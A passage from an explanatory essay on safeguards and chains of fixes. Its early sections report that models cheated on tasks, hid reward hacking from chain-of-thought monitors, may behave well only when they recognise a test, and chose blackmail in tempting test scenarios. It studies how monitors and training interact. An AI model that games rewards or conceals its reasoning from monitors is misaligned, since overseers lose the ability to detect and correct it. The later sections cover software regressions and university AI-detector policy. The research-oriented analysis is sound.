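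Part of the remedy is to reward honest reports that a task is impossible, as well as finished tasks, so that the agent has less to gain by breaking the rule. Baum and colleagues think this would make violations rarer but could not rule them out.

Baum and colleagues also argue that no test of behaviour can prove that a model obeys when nobody is watching, because a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so these models may have improved, become better at recognising tests, or both. Baum and colleagues' argument is about what training favours, and they don't claim that every trained model has learned to obey only when watched.

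Some models have learned to hide their reasoning. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained an agent against a monitor that read its chain of thought. The agent kept cheating but stopped revealing this in its reasoning.

Google got a similar result by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

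If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The penalty cut the hacks that the model mentioned by only about a tenth, from about 89 to 80, while silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A developer who looked only at the 61% drop would have thought the model was cheating much less.

The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. But Google also had a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, and that model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the penalized model to stop mentioning them.

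### Keeping the monitor out of training

Google cited the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A monitor that is not used in training can still flag problems for people to investigate, but training does not reward the model for appearing innocent to it.

A developer can learn more from clean reasoning, meaning reasoning with no mention of cheating, when the model stays silent about fewer of its hacks. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are hacks and honest answers never mention hacking. If the model stays silent about 11.2% of its hacks, an answer with clean reasoning has a 2.7% chance of being a hack. If it stays silent about 36.4%, the chance is 8.3%, so the same monitor is much less reassuring when it finds nothing.

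Keeping the monitor separate also has drawbacks. Developers who discover a new form of cheating in a model's reasoning can't use the quickest way to train it out. They have to fix the task that rewarded cheating, or find a way to recognise the cheating in the model's actions, which may be much harder. If they can do neither in time, they must delay the model or release it with a known fault.

Unpenalised reasoning may also contain things that a company doesn't want customers to see. The company can show only a summary, but that makes it harder for outsiders to check the model. In the programming study, GPT-5.6's reasoning was available only in summary, so the researchers had to find its justifications mainly in its reports to users.

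The separation is also hard to maintain fully. In the story-writing experiment, the reward model scored only the finished stories, yet habits spread to the reasoning. Without penalties, the share of reasoning passages that named the Reddit forum where the writing prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. Training on answers alone can therefore change the reasoning that a monitor reads.

Developers' decisions can have a similar effect. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model, of which 10 cheat openly and two cheat silently. If it discards every version that the monitor flags, 90 remain, two of which cheat silently. The share that cheat falls from 12% to about 2%, but the monitor can't detect the cheats that are left. Choosing once among finished models is still a much weaker pressure than penalising the reasoning at every step of training.

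### Rules and reasons

A patch-resistant problem may still be solvable. Yudkowsky gives the example of early AI researchers who tried to write logical rules for situations such as a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. They had to keep adding special cases, for instance to stop the program from concluding there was a burglar after it was told about an earthquake, because logical rules didn't suit the problem. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities, made these special cases unnecessary.

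Anthropic hopes that explaining its reasons to Claude will reduce the need for patches in a similar way. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which it uses to train the model and keeps separate from the rules for its safety classifiers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) explains at length how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why, whereas the previous version was a list of standalone principles. If Claude understands the purpose of a rule, it may be able to handle cases the rule's writers didn't foresee.

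Askell and colleagues also worry about the side effects of narrow rules. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional subject, even when this doesn't help the person. Claude might learn more generally to protect itself instead of caring for the people it talks to, which could make its behaviour worse in many other conversations.

Claude's constitution keeps firm rules for a few areas where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Fixed rules are easier to predict and check, and harder to get around with a clever argument. Under the constitution, Claude should also put safety first in most conflicts, which includes not undermining human oversight. The stated reason is that training may have left Claude with flawed values without anyone noticing, so people need to be able to correct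 it.

Some evidence suggests that explained reasons generalise better. Anthropic first tried training Claude on situations resembling its tests for misaligned behaviour. This improved the test results but not those of separate automated audits, so the company had made its tests less informative without making the model much safer. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably worked better, even though this material looked nothing like the tests. In one experiment, it cut misaligned behaviour by more than a factor of three.

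Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on examples of good behaviour reduced a model's blackmail rate from 22% to 15% in a test that tempts it to commit blackmail. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. A 3-million-token set of conversations in which the AI advises people on ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of training material that imitated the test.

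Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. They found that two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. So Armstrong's robot might learn the right lesson from its vase rules if someone first explained what the rules were for.

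This evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic and researchers working with it, and none of the experiments compares the new constitution with the old one. The comparison of 15% with 3% is the most useful because it isolates the effect of adding reasons. But a model could have a low blackmail rate in a test because it has learned to recognise the test, a weakness that Baum and colleagues describe.

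What a model learns from documents may also not survive later reinforcement learning. Other experiments had found that models which learn to cheat can become misaligned in unrelated ways. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers tried to break that link by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then rewarded it for cheating on programming problems, and the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. The documents taught a much odder lesson than Claude's constitution does, but the result suggests that explanations alone may not be enough when rewards work against them.

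Baum and colleagues accept that training on documents doesn't assign a penalty to breaking a rule, so that part of their argument doesn't apply to this kind of training. They still object that it provides no evidence of how a model behaves unobserved. For rules that no gain should outweigh, they would rather make violations impossible. An email agent without permission to forward confidential messages can't forward them, whatever it has learned, although it could still reveal their contents in its own words.

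## When a chain of fixes converges

Some patches to a trained system create problems that need more patches. Whether such a chain of fixes converges depends on its reproduction ratio, r, which is the average amount of new harm created by fixing one unit of existing harm. This is like the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people that one patient infects.

A chain of fixes can be modeled as a branching process, which Francis Galton and Henry Watson developed in the 1870s to study how family names die out. In their model, each man has some number of sons, who may have sons of their own. Here, each harm is like a man, and the new harms created by fixing it are like his sons.

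Nobody seems to have measured r for an AI safeguard, so applying the model to detectors or classifiers is only an illustration. The best real figures come from software, where programmers record their fixes and often the bugs those fixes caused.

### One kind of harm

Start with H units of harm. Fixing them creates rH new units, fixing those creates r²H, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

H + rH + r²H + … = H ÷ (1 − r)

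If r is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit.

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks estimated that fixing a software defect has a 20% to 50% chance of introducing another. He had managed the development of OS/360, a large IBM operating system, but gave no data for the estimate. If each bad fix adds one defect, r is between 0.2 and 0.5, and fixing one original defect and all the defects that follow from it takes 1.25 to 2 fixes on average.

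A chain of fixes can converge and still cause a lot of harm. When r is above 0.5, the fixes create more harm in total than the original problem did, and at 0.9 they create nine units of harm for each original unit. Even that may be worth accepting if the original harm would otherwise recur every year.

A fix can also fail to repair the harm. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) therefore uses separate probabilities for removing a fault and introducing one. If a fix removes the fault with probability p and adds a new faults on average, then

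r = (1 − p) + a

If 90% of fixes work and one in ten adds a fault, then r, the average number of faults left after an attempt to fix one, is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Fixing reduces the number of faults on average only if p, the share of fixes that work, is greater than a, the average number of faults each fix adds.

Because r is an average, one chain says little about it. Imagine that a fix has a 40% chance of causing no new problem and a 60% chance of causing two, so r is 1.2. A chain dies out if the first fix is clean or if both of the new problems lead to chains that die out. The probability q of this satisfies

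q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

The smaller solution, 2/3, is the right one, so two chains in three end by themselves. A developer who followed just one chain could easily conclude that the fixes were working. The chance that ten such chains all end by themselves is less than 2%.

### Two kinds of harm

A single ratio doesn't distinguish between kinds of harm, but many AI safeguards involve a tradeoff between preventing misuse and avoiding harm to innocent people. A classifier that stops a weapon maker may also block a vaccine researcher, and a scheme that restores the researcher's access may let in an impostor. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate such a case.

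| | Fixing one unit of misuse creates | Fixing one unit of harm to innocents creates |
|---|---|---|
| New misuse | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| New harm to innocents | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The four numbers form a matrix, K = [[0.3, 0.2], [0.4, 0.1]], where K_ij is the harm of type i that comes from fixing one unit of type j. Misuse is type 1 and harm to innocents is type 2. The largest eigenvalue of K takes over the role of r. It is the factor by which harm grows or shrinks in each round once the mix of the two types has settled down, and the chain converges if it is below 1. Here it is 0.5. The total harm is

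total = (I − K)⁻¹ × starting harm

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. One unit of misuse leads to 1.64 units of misuse in all, including the original unit, and 0.73 units of harm to innocents.

Now suppose helping innocent users becomes much riskier, perhaps because impostors learn to pass the identity check. Fixing one unit of harm to innocent users now creates 1.6 units of misuse instead of 0.2. The largest eigenvalue rises to about 1.006, and the chain diverges.

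| Round of fixes | New harm of both types, original case | New harm of both types, riskier case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.86 |

In both cases, the first fix replaces one unit of harm with 0.7, so a developer who checked only the first round would see the same improvement. In the riskier case, however, each later round adds between 0.78 and 0.89 units, and the new harm totals 8.3 units after ten rounds. The amount added each round keeps growing, though very slowly.

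With two types of harm, there is a simpler test that doesn't require eigenvalues. If neither type reproduces itself at a rate of 1 or more, the chain converges when

K₁₂ × K₂₁ < (1 − K₁₁) × (1 − K₂₂)

The right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The left-hand side is 0.08 in the original case and 0.64 in the riskier one. If a company divides the work, a security team that counts only misuse would measure a ratio of 0.3, and a support team that counts only blocked customers would measure 0.1. Each team could report success while creating enough new problems for the other to keep the chain going.

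Software security has a similar tradeoff, because a patch must stop an attack without breaking the program. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested AI agents on flaws in programs that act on a language model's output. On average, 72.3% of their patches passed the security tests or the functional tests but not both. A follow-up fix to one of these patches has to correct the failure without breaking what already works.

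### What programmers have measured

Later estimates of r for operating systems fall near the bottom of Brooks's range or below it. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. The figure was 39% for fixes to concurrency bugs, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another.

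An incorrect fix may add a new bug or leave some of the old one, and either way it requires another fix. If each incorrect fix leads to one more, r is about 0.15 to 0.24, and a bug takes 1.17 to 1.32 fixes on average. Brooks thought many fixes go wrong because the person making them did not write the code. The study supports this to some extent, since developers who had never worked on the files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

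Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, studied chains in which the fix for one bug introduces another. They collected 1,579 regression bugs, where a change breaks something that used to work, and matched them to the changes that had caused and fixed them. Of the 1,542 changes that fixed a bug, 60 (3.9%) had introduced another regression in the collection. These produced 100 chains, many of them overlapping, which together contained only 133 bugs. Judging by the number of links, about 95 chains had two bugs and five had three.

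These chain lengths fit a low and fairly steady r. If 3.9% of fixes cause another regression, about 4% of the chains that reach a second bug should reach a third, and about 5% did. This check is rough because of the overlaps, but it gives no sign that later fixes in a chain were much more likely to cause a regression than the first.

The 3.9% figure probably underestimates r. The researchers could count a regression only if somebody had reported it and they could identify the change responsible. They also did not count fixes that left part of the old bug in place. *Hardening the Fuzzing Ecosystem Through Automated Seed Generation* (Wu, 2025) gives a figure of about 6% for incorrect patches to the Linux kernel, some of which create new security flaws.

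The chains were rare, but in one version of Linux they accounted for 43.6% of the total time it took to fix regression bugs. A bug in a chain took about 2.4 times as long to fix as an isolated one. An r that counts every bug equally can therefore understate how much time a chain takes.

One chain of three bugs lasted 290 days. To stop a crash on some Intel graphics chips, developers limited the memory that Linux could map for those chips. The new code misjudged the memory size on an older chip, and the correction for that chip caused a third bug. One developer wrote that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". Most bugs in the chains were in code that deals with hardware, which is hard to test because no developer owns every machine that runs Linux.

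In *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, Corbet (2022) asked whether Linux developers fix bugs faster than they add them. When they fix a bug, they usually name the change that caused it, so Corbet could count the bugs that each release introduced and the bugs it fixed. The number introduced levelled out at about 1,200 to 1,400 per release. From version 5.1 onwards, more bugs were fixed than introduced.

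That count includes bugs from new features as well as from fixes. If developers fix more bugs than all their changes introduce, r for the fixes alone must be below 1. But the count for recent releases is too low, because many of their bugs are still undiscovered. By 2022, developers had made 355 fixes for bugs from before April 2005, and they were still finding more. Corbet therefore concluded only that developers "may well be" gaining ground.

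### Patches written by AI

Evidence is mixed on whether AI agents' code changes cause more bugs than people's. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 2,012 changes by agents and 4,063 by people in popular open-source projects, nearly all from the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agents' changes needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of the people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

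*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared 2,275 changes by agents with 2,275 by people and found that the agents' changes led to bugs about as often as people's, or slightly less. It used the same public dataset but identified bug fixes by looking for words such as "fix" and "crash" in the descriptions of later changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had an AI judge check nearly all the possible fixes, after testing its verdicts against human annotators', so their result is probably more reliable.

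*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) also reports mixed results. Changes by three agents came just before human bug fixes 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as the agents' share of all changes would predict. But developers undid changes by one agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than changes by people.

These studies covered changes of every kind, so none of them measures r for fixes. They also looked at single changes that a project had accepted, and agents may do worse when they build on their own work. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 chains of related bugs from real Python projects, with about three bugs per chain. Seven AI models fixed an average of 58.9% of the bugs when the earlier bugs already had the human developers' fixes, but only 36.5% when the models had to build on their own patches.

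Part of the drop must come from earlier bugs that the models failed to fix, but some patches also did damage. In one chain, an agent rewrote three files it didn't need to touch. The next bug involved two of those files, and the agent's fix failed all eight tests. So r can rise along a chain, though the Linux chains showed no clear sign of it.

Some chains of fixes neither die out nor grow. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small language models look for bugs in short programs and correct them, with each round starting from the previous round's output. The models had no tests to run and no record of earlier rounds. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began with correct programs and changed one thing at a time, it broke 29% of the working programs and repaired 6% of the broken ones in each round. It did better when it began with incorrect programs and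 rewrote the whole file, breaking 7% and repairing 10%.

In many runs, the model ended up adding and removing the same changes indefinitely. Some of these loops alternated between a working program and a broken one. Today's coding agents are far more capable and can run tests, so these rates don't apply to them.

The experiment does expose a gap in the basic model, which assumes that people fix only real harms. The small models did much of their damage by "fixing" programs that had nothing wrong with them. If false alarms add b units of harm in every round, the harm per round settles at

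b ÷ (1 − r)

instead of falling to zero. In the earlier university example, a detector wrongly flagged 88 honest essays in every 10,000. If this happened each term, and dealing with each unit of harm created another half a unit, the harm would settle at 176 units a term. Each chain would converge, but new ones would keep starting.

### What raises or lowers the ratio

Unlike software bugs, people who want to get past a safeguard adapt to it. When cheats use a humanizer as effective as the one in the Notre Dame study, p falls because the cheating continues undetected. Training can also lower p without an opponent, as patch resistance shows. Either way, r will probably be higher than for ordinary bugs, and a ratio measured before people adapt will be too low.

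Old measurements also become unreliable as models become more capable, because a patch that worked on one model may fail on a stronger one that can find more ways around it. But stronger models can help with repairs too, for example by testing a patch more thoroughly, so progress in AI could raise or lower r.

Visible side effects are easier to correct. Linux has many users who quickly notice when an update breaks something. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, the time between resolving one bug and receiving a report of the next added only 5.7% to the average fixing time. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes in the first 30 days came within a week. By contrast, when an admissions officer silently marks down an honest essay for sounding like AI, nobody will correct the error or count it when estimating r.

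Learning from one fix lowers r if the lesson carries over to the next, as when Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses. Programmers can similarly rerun all their old tests after each fix, as Brooks recommended, though he warned that this was very costly.

Testing can prevent damage without losing many good fixes. In *TDAD* (2026), no AI patch both solved its problem and broke something else, so a check that rejected damaging patches would reject few successful ones. When agents used a map of the relevant tests, the share of problems they solved fell only from 31% to 29%. A record of past work may not be enough by itself to raise the success rate. When Jin and colleagues let agents keep their conversation history from one bug to the next, the rate was 36.9%, almost the same as without it.

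Added complexity raises r. Brooks describes a study by Lehman and Belady of successive releases of a large operating system. The number of modules, or separate parts of the program, grew steadily, but the number affected by each release grew exponentially. Programmers spent more and more of their effort on flaws introduced by earlier fixes, until fixing made no net progress.

A chain like that can seem to converge for a long time. If r starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 each round, 100 units of harm fall to about 15 after five rounds and then begin to grow.

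Large or difficult changes may need more repairs even in a new system. Within the same project, an agent's change that took ten times as many commits (saved steps) as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) studied 1,210 bug fixes by AI agents and found that some agents introduced more code-quality problems than others mainly because their changes were larger. Difficult problems also tend to need bigger changes, so splitting the same work into smaller patches might help less than these figures suggest.

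### What is known about three kinds of fix

Estimating r requires measuring both the harm a fix removes and the harm it creates. The studies of software come closest to doing this.

| | Text detectors | Safety classifiers | Software patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harm from a fix | False accusations, spending on evasion tools, loss of privacy to writing logs | Blocked research, identity checks, misuse by people who pass them | New bugs |
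| What researchers have measured | False-positive rates, and miss rates before and after humanizing | Refusals and successful attacks in successive versions | The share of fixes that are wrong or cause another bug |
| What is missing | How much cheating detectors prevent, and how many flags lead to a penalty | How much misuse classifiers prevent, and what the blocked work was worth | The severity of the bugs, and those nobody has found |
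| Estimate of r | None | None | About 0.04 to 0.24 in operating systems, or 0.2 to 0.5 by Brooks's estimate |
| Likely direction | Up when humanizers improve, down when detectors catch up | Down while the blocked subjects stay the same, less clear when they expand | Down with better testing, up with age and complexity |

A detector's reproduction ratio depends not only on its false-positive rate but also on how much harm each false flag causes and how much cheating the detector prevents. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest essays could have a high r if it prevents little cheating and each flag leads to a hearing, or a low r if it deters many cheats and teachers handle flags carefully. Similarly, the fall in refusals between versions of Anthropic's classifiers shows that one side effect shrank, but not how much harm each refusal caused or how much misuse the classifiers prevented.

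### Where the model can mislead

Whether the chain converges doesn't depend on the exchange rate between very different harms, such as one student's wrongful punishment and another student's undetected cheating. Suppose that in the original two-harm example, each unit of harm to innocents counts for ten times as much. The first fix then replaces one unit of harm with 0.3 + 4 = 4.3 units, but the largest eigenvalue is still 0.5, so the chain still converges.

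The exchange rate does affect whether the safeguard is worth having. With the heavier weight, one unit of misuse leads to a total of about 8.9 weighted units instead of 2.4. So two people who disagree about how bad a false accusation is could agree that the chain converges but disagree about whether to start it.

Averages across people can hide a group for whom the chain diverges. Suppose 95 units of harm fall on people whose ratio is 0.2, and five fall on people whose ratio is 1.2. The average ratio is 0.25, and total harm drops from 100 to 25, then to 11 and 9.4. After that it rises, with nearly all of it falling on the second group. Students whose natural style often triggers a detector could be in that group if each new check also counted against them. A larger matrix, with a separate row and column for each group, would show the problem, but only if somebody collected separate figures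 for those students.

Rare disasters are even harder to see in an average. If 999 fixes in 1,000 each create 0.1 units of harm and the other creates 500, r is 0.6. If the rare failure creates 1,000 units instead, r is 1.1. In either case, someone who observed 100 fixes would have about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster and therefore estimating r at 0.1. CrowdStrike's customers, for example, had months of harmless updates before the outage. The model also assumes that people can repair whatever harm a fix creates, but some harm is permanent, such as a death or the theft of a passport photo.

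Finally, a chain may converge too slowly to matter. Suppose each round lasts six months. At an r of 0.5, the new harm per round falls below 1% of the original after seven rounds, or three and a half years. At 0.9, it takes 44 rounds, or 22 years. ChatGPT has been available for about four years, or eight such rounds. After that many rounds at 0.9, the new harm per round would still be 43% of the original, and by then students and teachers would be dealing with very different chatbots.

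## When to remove a safeguard or redesign what it protects

Instead of waiting for a chain of fixes to converge, an organisation can withdraw the safeguard or change the activity so that it needs less protection. Universities have begun to do both with AI detectors.

### Removing the hazard first

In the 1970s, the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for changing the activity itself. In June 1974, tens of tonnes of hot cyclohexane escaped from a chemical plant at Flixborough in England, and the explosion killed 28 people. Many companies responded by adding protective equipment. Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI, asked why the plant had held so much cyclohexane. Only about 6% of it reacted on each pass through the reactors, so the plant had to keep the rest circulating. A process that converted more on each pass would have needed much less cyclohexane, and a leak would have done less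 damage.

Kletz's 1978 article *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* described an approach that became known as inherently safer design. Engineers first try to remove or reduce a hazard, and add protection only against what remains. Removing an explosive chemical protects people even if an alarm fails or someone switches it off.

One of his examples was nitroglycerine. Factories once made it in batches of about a ton while an operator watched the temperature. The operator sat on a one-legged stool so that he would fall off if he dozed. A later process held only about a kilogram at a time, so a sleepy operator could do far less damage.

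Inherently safer designs can have side effects too. A plant with smaller storage tanks needs more frequent deliveries, which moves some of the risk from its neighbours to people along the delivery routes.

In education, the hazard is an unsupervised essay that counts towards a degree, because a student can gain by handing in one written by a chatbot. A university can reduce that hazard by supervising the work that counts most, or by allowing AI in the essay and giving it less weight. Switching off its AI detector without making either change is like removing a chemical plant's gas alarms without emptying its tanks, which would make the plant more dangerous.

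### Universities that switched detectors off

OpenAI was one of the first organisations to withdraw an AI-text detector. The free tool, released in January 2023, caught 26% of AI-written texts in the company's own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If AI had written 12% of a university's essays, only about 28% of the essays flagged would have been AI-written. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

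The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025. Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research on unreliability and on bias against students whose first language is not English. The university's own tests found no clear advantage, and the software rated human writing as 100% AI more than once. Waterloo also objected to paying for it in US dollars. Its statement that no product can effectively identify AI text goes too far, given Pangram's results on text that nobody has humanized. But the detector's poor results in Waterloo's own tests were reason enough to drop it, even if other detectors work.

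Curtin University in Western Australia turned off Turnitin's AI detector at the start of 2026. It has also divided its assessments into secure and open tasks. In slides on this plan, the University of Sydney asks whether anyone can reliably ban AI from the open tasks.

Washington State University cancelled its contract in February 2026, mainly because of false accusations. Davis also warned instructors that sending students' work to an outside detector could violate privacy law and students' intellectual property rights, and named six other American research universities that had banned Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases.

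Indiana University's Kelley School of Business has not approved any AI detectors. According to Tom's Guide's *A major university just banned AI detectors*, its guidance for staff calls them "highly unreliable", especially on short assignments and work by multilingual students. The school wants instructors to ask students to explain their reasoning, document how their work developed and answer unexpected questions about it afterwards.

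### Two-lane assessment

Davis pointed instructors to a more complete redesign, the University of Sydney's *Sydney Assessment Framework*, which puts every assessment into one of two lanes.

| | Lane 1: secure | Lane 2: open |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To check what students have learned | To help students learn |
| Examples | Exams, tests, live oral exams, supervised practical work, placements | Essays, dissertations, data analysis, presentations, quizzes |
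| Supervision | In person | None required |
| Use of AI | The examiner decides | Teachers can't ban or restrict it |
| Level of planning | Mainly the whole degree | Mainly the single course |

Lane 1 assessments can include AI. For example, an examiner might watch an architecture student use an image generator in a mock client meeting. In lane 2, teachers can advise students not to use AI but can't forbid it. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* explains that a ban nobody can enforce makes the results less valid. Students who obey the ban have to compete with students who use AI anyway.

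The University of Sydney secures assessment across the whole degree, so some courses may have only open tasks. A science student might practise laboratory skills in several such courses, then take an oral exam and a supervised skills test in a final project course. A degree could also have one secure task at the end of each year that students must pass, with more than one attempt allowed. A student who had let a chatbot do all the open work would probably fail that task. One assignment can also combine open and secure assessment, as when a student prepares a presentation with AI and then answers live questions about it.

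In 2024, Sydney's students made more than 2.2 million assessment submissions but sat exams and tests about 287,000 times. Securing every task by supervising it would mean almost eight times as many sittings, though some of the other work was already supervised.

This redesign removes most of the need for a detector. In lane 2, using AI breaks no rule, so a false flag can't lead to an accusation. In lane 1, a person watches the student work. But this supervision could start a new chain of fixes, because supervisors now have to look for smart glasses and earpieces. The University of Sydney's *TL;DR* also lists online oral exams among the formats that AI puts at risk.

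Even when a university has checked that a degree as a whole reflects a student's own learning, some of the grades within it may not. An employer reading a transcript can't tell how much of a good mark in an essay-based course came from a chatbot. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), from Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, offers universities three ways to assure learning: across the whole degree, within every course, or by a mixture of the two. The University of New England made securing every course the default but allowed exceptions where that was not feasible, and its humanities departments chose to secure their degrees at selected points. The University of Newcastle's *Assessment Framework* made security within each course the minimum expectation for 2026, unless the university had approved another plan.

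### Results and costs

There is little evidence on results. The new categories took effect in the second semester of 2025, according to the University of Sydney's *Assessment feedback framework*, so nobody has yet completed a three-year degree under them. The University of Bath in England has a similar model. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) write in *Making AI work for students* that it has made Bath's assessments more resilient, but they give no figures.

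The drawbacks are clearer, though nobody has added them up either. Sydney tells its staff that secure assessment is expensive, intrusive and inconvenient, and expects the workload to grow. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, observes that most English universities are attempting such changes without a roadmap or much money.

Distance students can't easily come to campus for an exam. Sydney insists on in-person supervision, but Future Campus' *New Assessment Framework measures learning* (2026) argues that well-controlled online assessment can leave a better record than many exam rooms. Its contributors have an interest in this conclusion, since the article describes their own work with universities. Remote supervision also usually involves cameras and screen recording in students' homes, which brings back the privacy problems of writing logs.

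Disabled students may lose more than others under two-lane assessment. *The off-ramp*, a blog post by themindfile, argues that this system will undo progress on inclusive education, because only the secure tasks count as proof that a student deserves a degree. A student who writes well with more time and familiar software may do badly in a timed exam. Sydney plans adjustments for such students, but they have to ask for them, and each adjustment adds to the staff's work. AI can also help some disabled and second-language students follow their courses, and they may lose that help in a secure task.

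Supervised tests can be stressful. In a 2018 review of 238 studies, Nathaniel von der Embse and colleagues found that students with more test anxiety tended to do worse on exams and other measures of achievement. That doesn't prove that anxiety lowered their marks, since struggling students have more reason to be anxious. Oral exams favour people who think quickly and speak comfortably over people who think slowly and write well, as Goldbach (2026) points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*.

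Goldbach also worries that students will write less. An oral exam doesn't teach anyone to research a question for six weeks and rebuild an argument that has failed. He sells software that documents the writing process, so he gains if universities keep essays, but the concern is reasonable. Sydney does keep essays and dissertations in lane 2, but it's hard to decide how much they should count. The university accepts that marks motivate students and suggests giving lane 2 the greater weight, but some of its departments are considering grading only lane 1. Students can still raise their grades with a chatbot if essays count for a lot, but fewer will work hard on essays that count for nothing.

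Smaller redesigns have tradeoffs too. A teacher can make an essay question more specific so that chatbots answer it less well. But according to the British government's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment advice note*, more specific tasks can sometimes increase the risk of other forms of malpractice.

### The case against removal

A university that drops its AI detector and changes nothing else leaves its essays open to cheating. In November 2026, the Office for Students, which regulates English universities, published research with Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching. They spoke to 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. Its report, *Making AI work for students* (2026), concludes that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments "to a high standard" without showing the knowledge those assessments are meant to test.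 Students described classmates who used AI to finish assessments in minutes and got marks similar to their own.

These were interviews and group discussions, so they can't measure what share of assessments AI can complete or how many students cheat. An earlier experiment supports the main finding. In 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues reported submitting AI-written answers to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of 33 invented students. The markers failed to flag 94% of the answers and on average gave the AI-written work higher grades than real students' work.

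Training markers to be more suspicious may not help. FE Week quotes Gray Mytton of NCFE, a British organisation that awards qualifications, as saying that research found such training increased false positives.

Josh Fleming, director of strategy at the Office for Students, told the Financial Times that AI detectors are too unreliable to use in disciplinary cases, and that universities should design assessments in which cheating isn't an option. His reasoning is close to Kletz's. 凤凰网's *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, adds that universities could face fines if they fail to prevent misuse of AI.

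Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that the regulator urged universities to consider returning to in-person and closed-book exams. Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, called such a return the "worst thing" universities could do, in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026). But the regulator also supports innovative assessments that make responsible use of AI, as Rust (2026) notes in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*.

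In the Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, some staff complained that the university had withdrawn its detector in the middle of a semester with almost no warning. The senate found the timing understandable because the subscription was up for renewal, but agreed that staff had needed more notice. Teachers of online and writing-heavy courses were especially worried because they couldn't simply switch to in-person tests.

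Those staff also made a better argument for keeping the detector. University rules already prohibited cases based only on a score, and some teachers used the score just as a reason to look further, for instance by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, accepts this kind of use. Its *Complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* advises universities to weigh a detector's output against other evidence, and allows them to test a student's understanding in a viva (an oral exam). Examiners in a viva should usually consider how long ago the student did the work.

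Using a detector to choose students for such conversations can be much more productive than choosing them at random. In the earlier university example, AI wrote 12% of all the essays but 92% of the flagged ones. If every cheat used a humanizer, AI would still have written 35% of the flagged essays.

But some honest students would be called in repeatedly because of their writing style, and a conversation that starts with a score can easily turn into an accusation, as it did for Orion Newby at Adelphi. A teacher could reduce both problems by also inviting some students at random, so that an invitation doesn't imply guilt.

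### Choosing between the options

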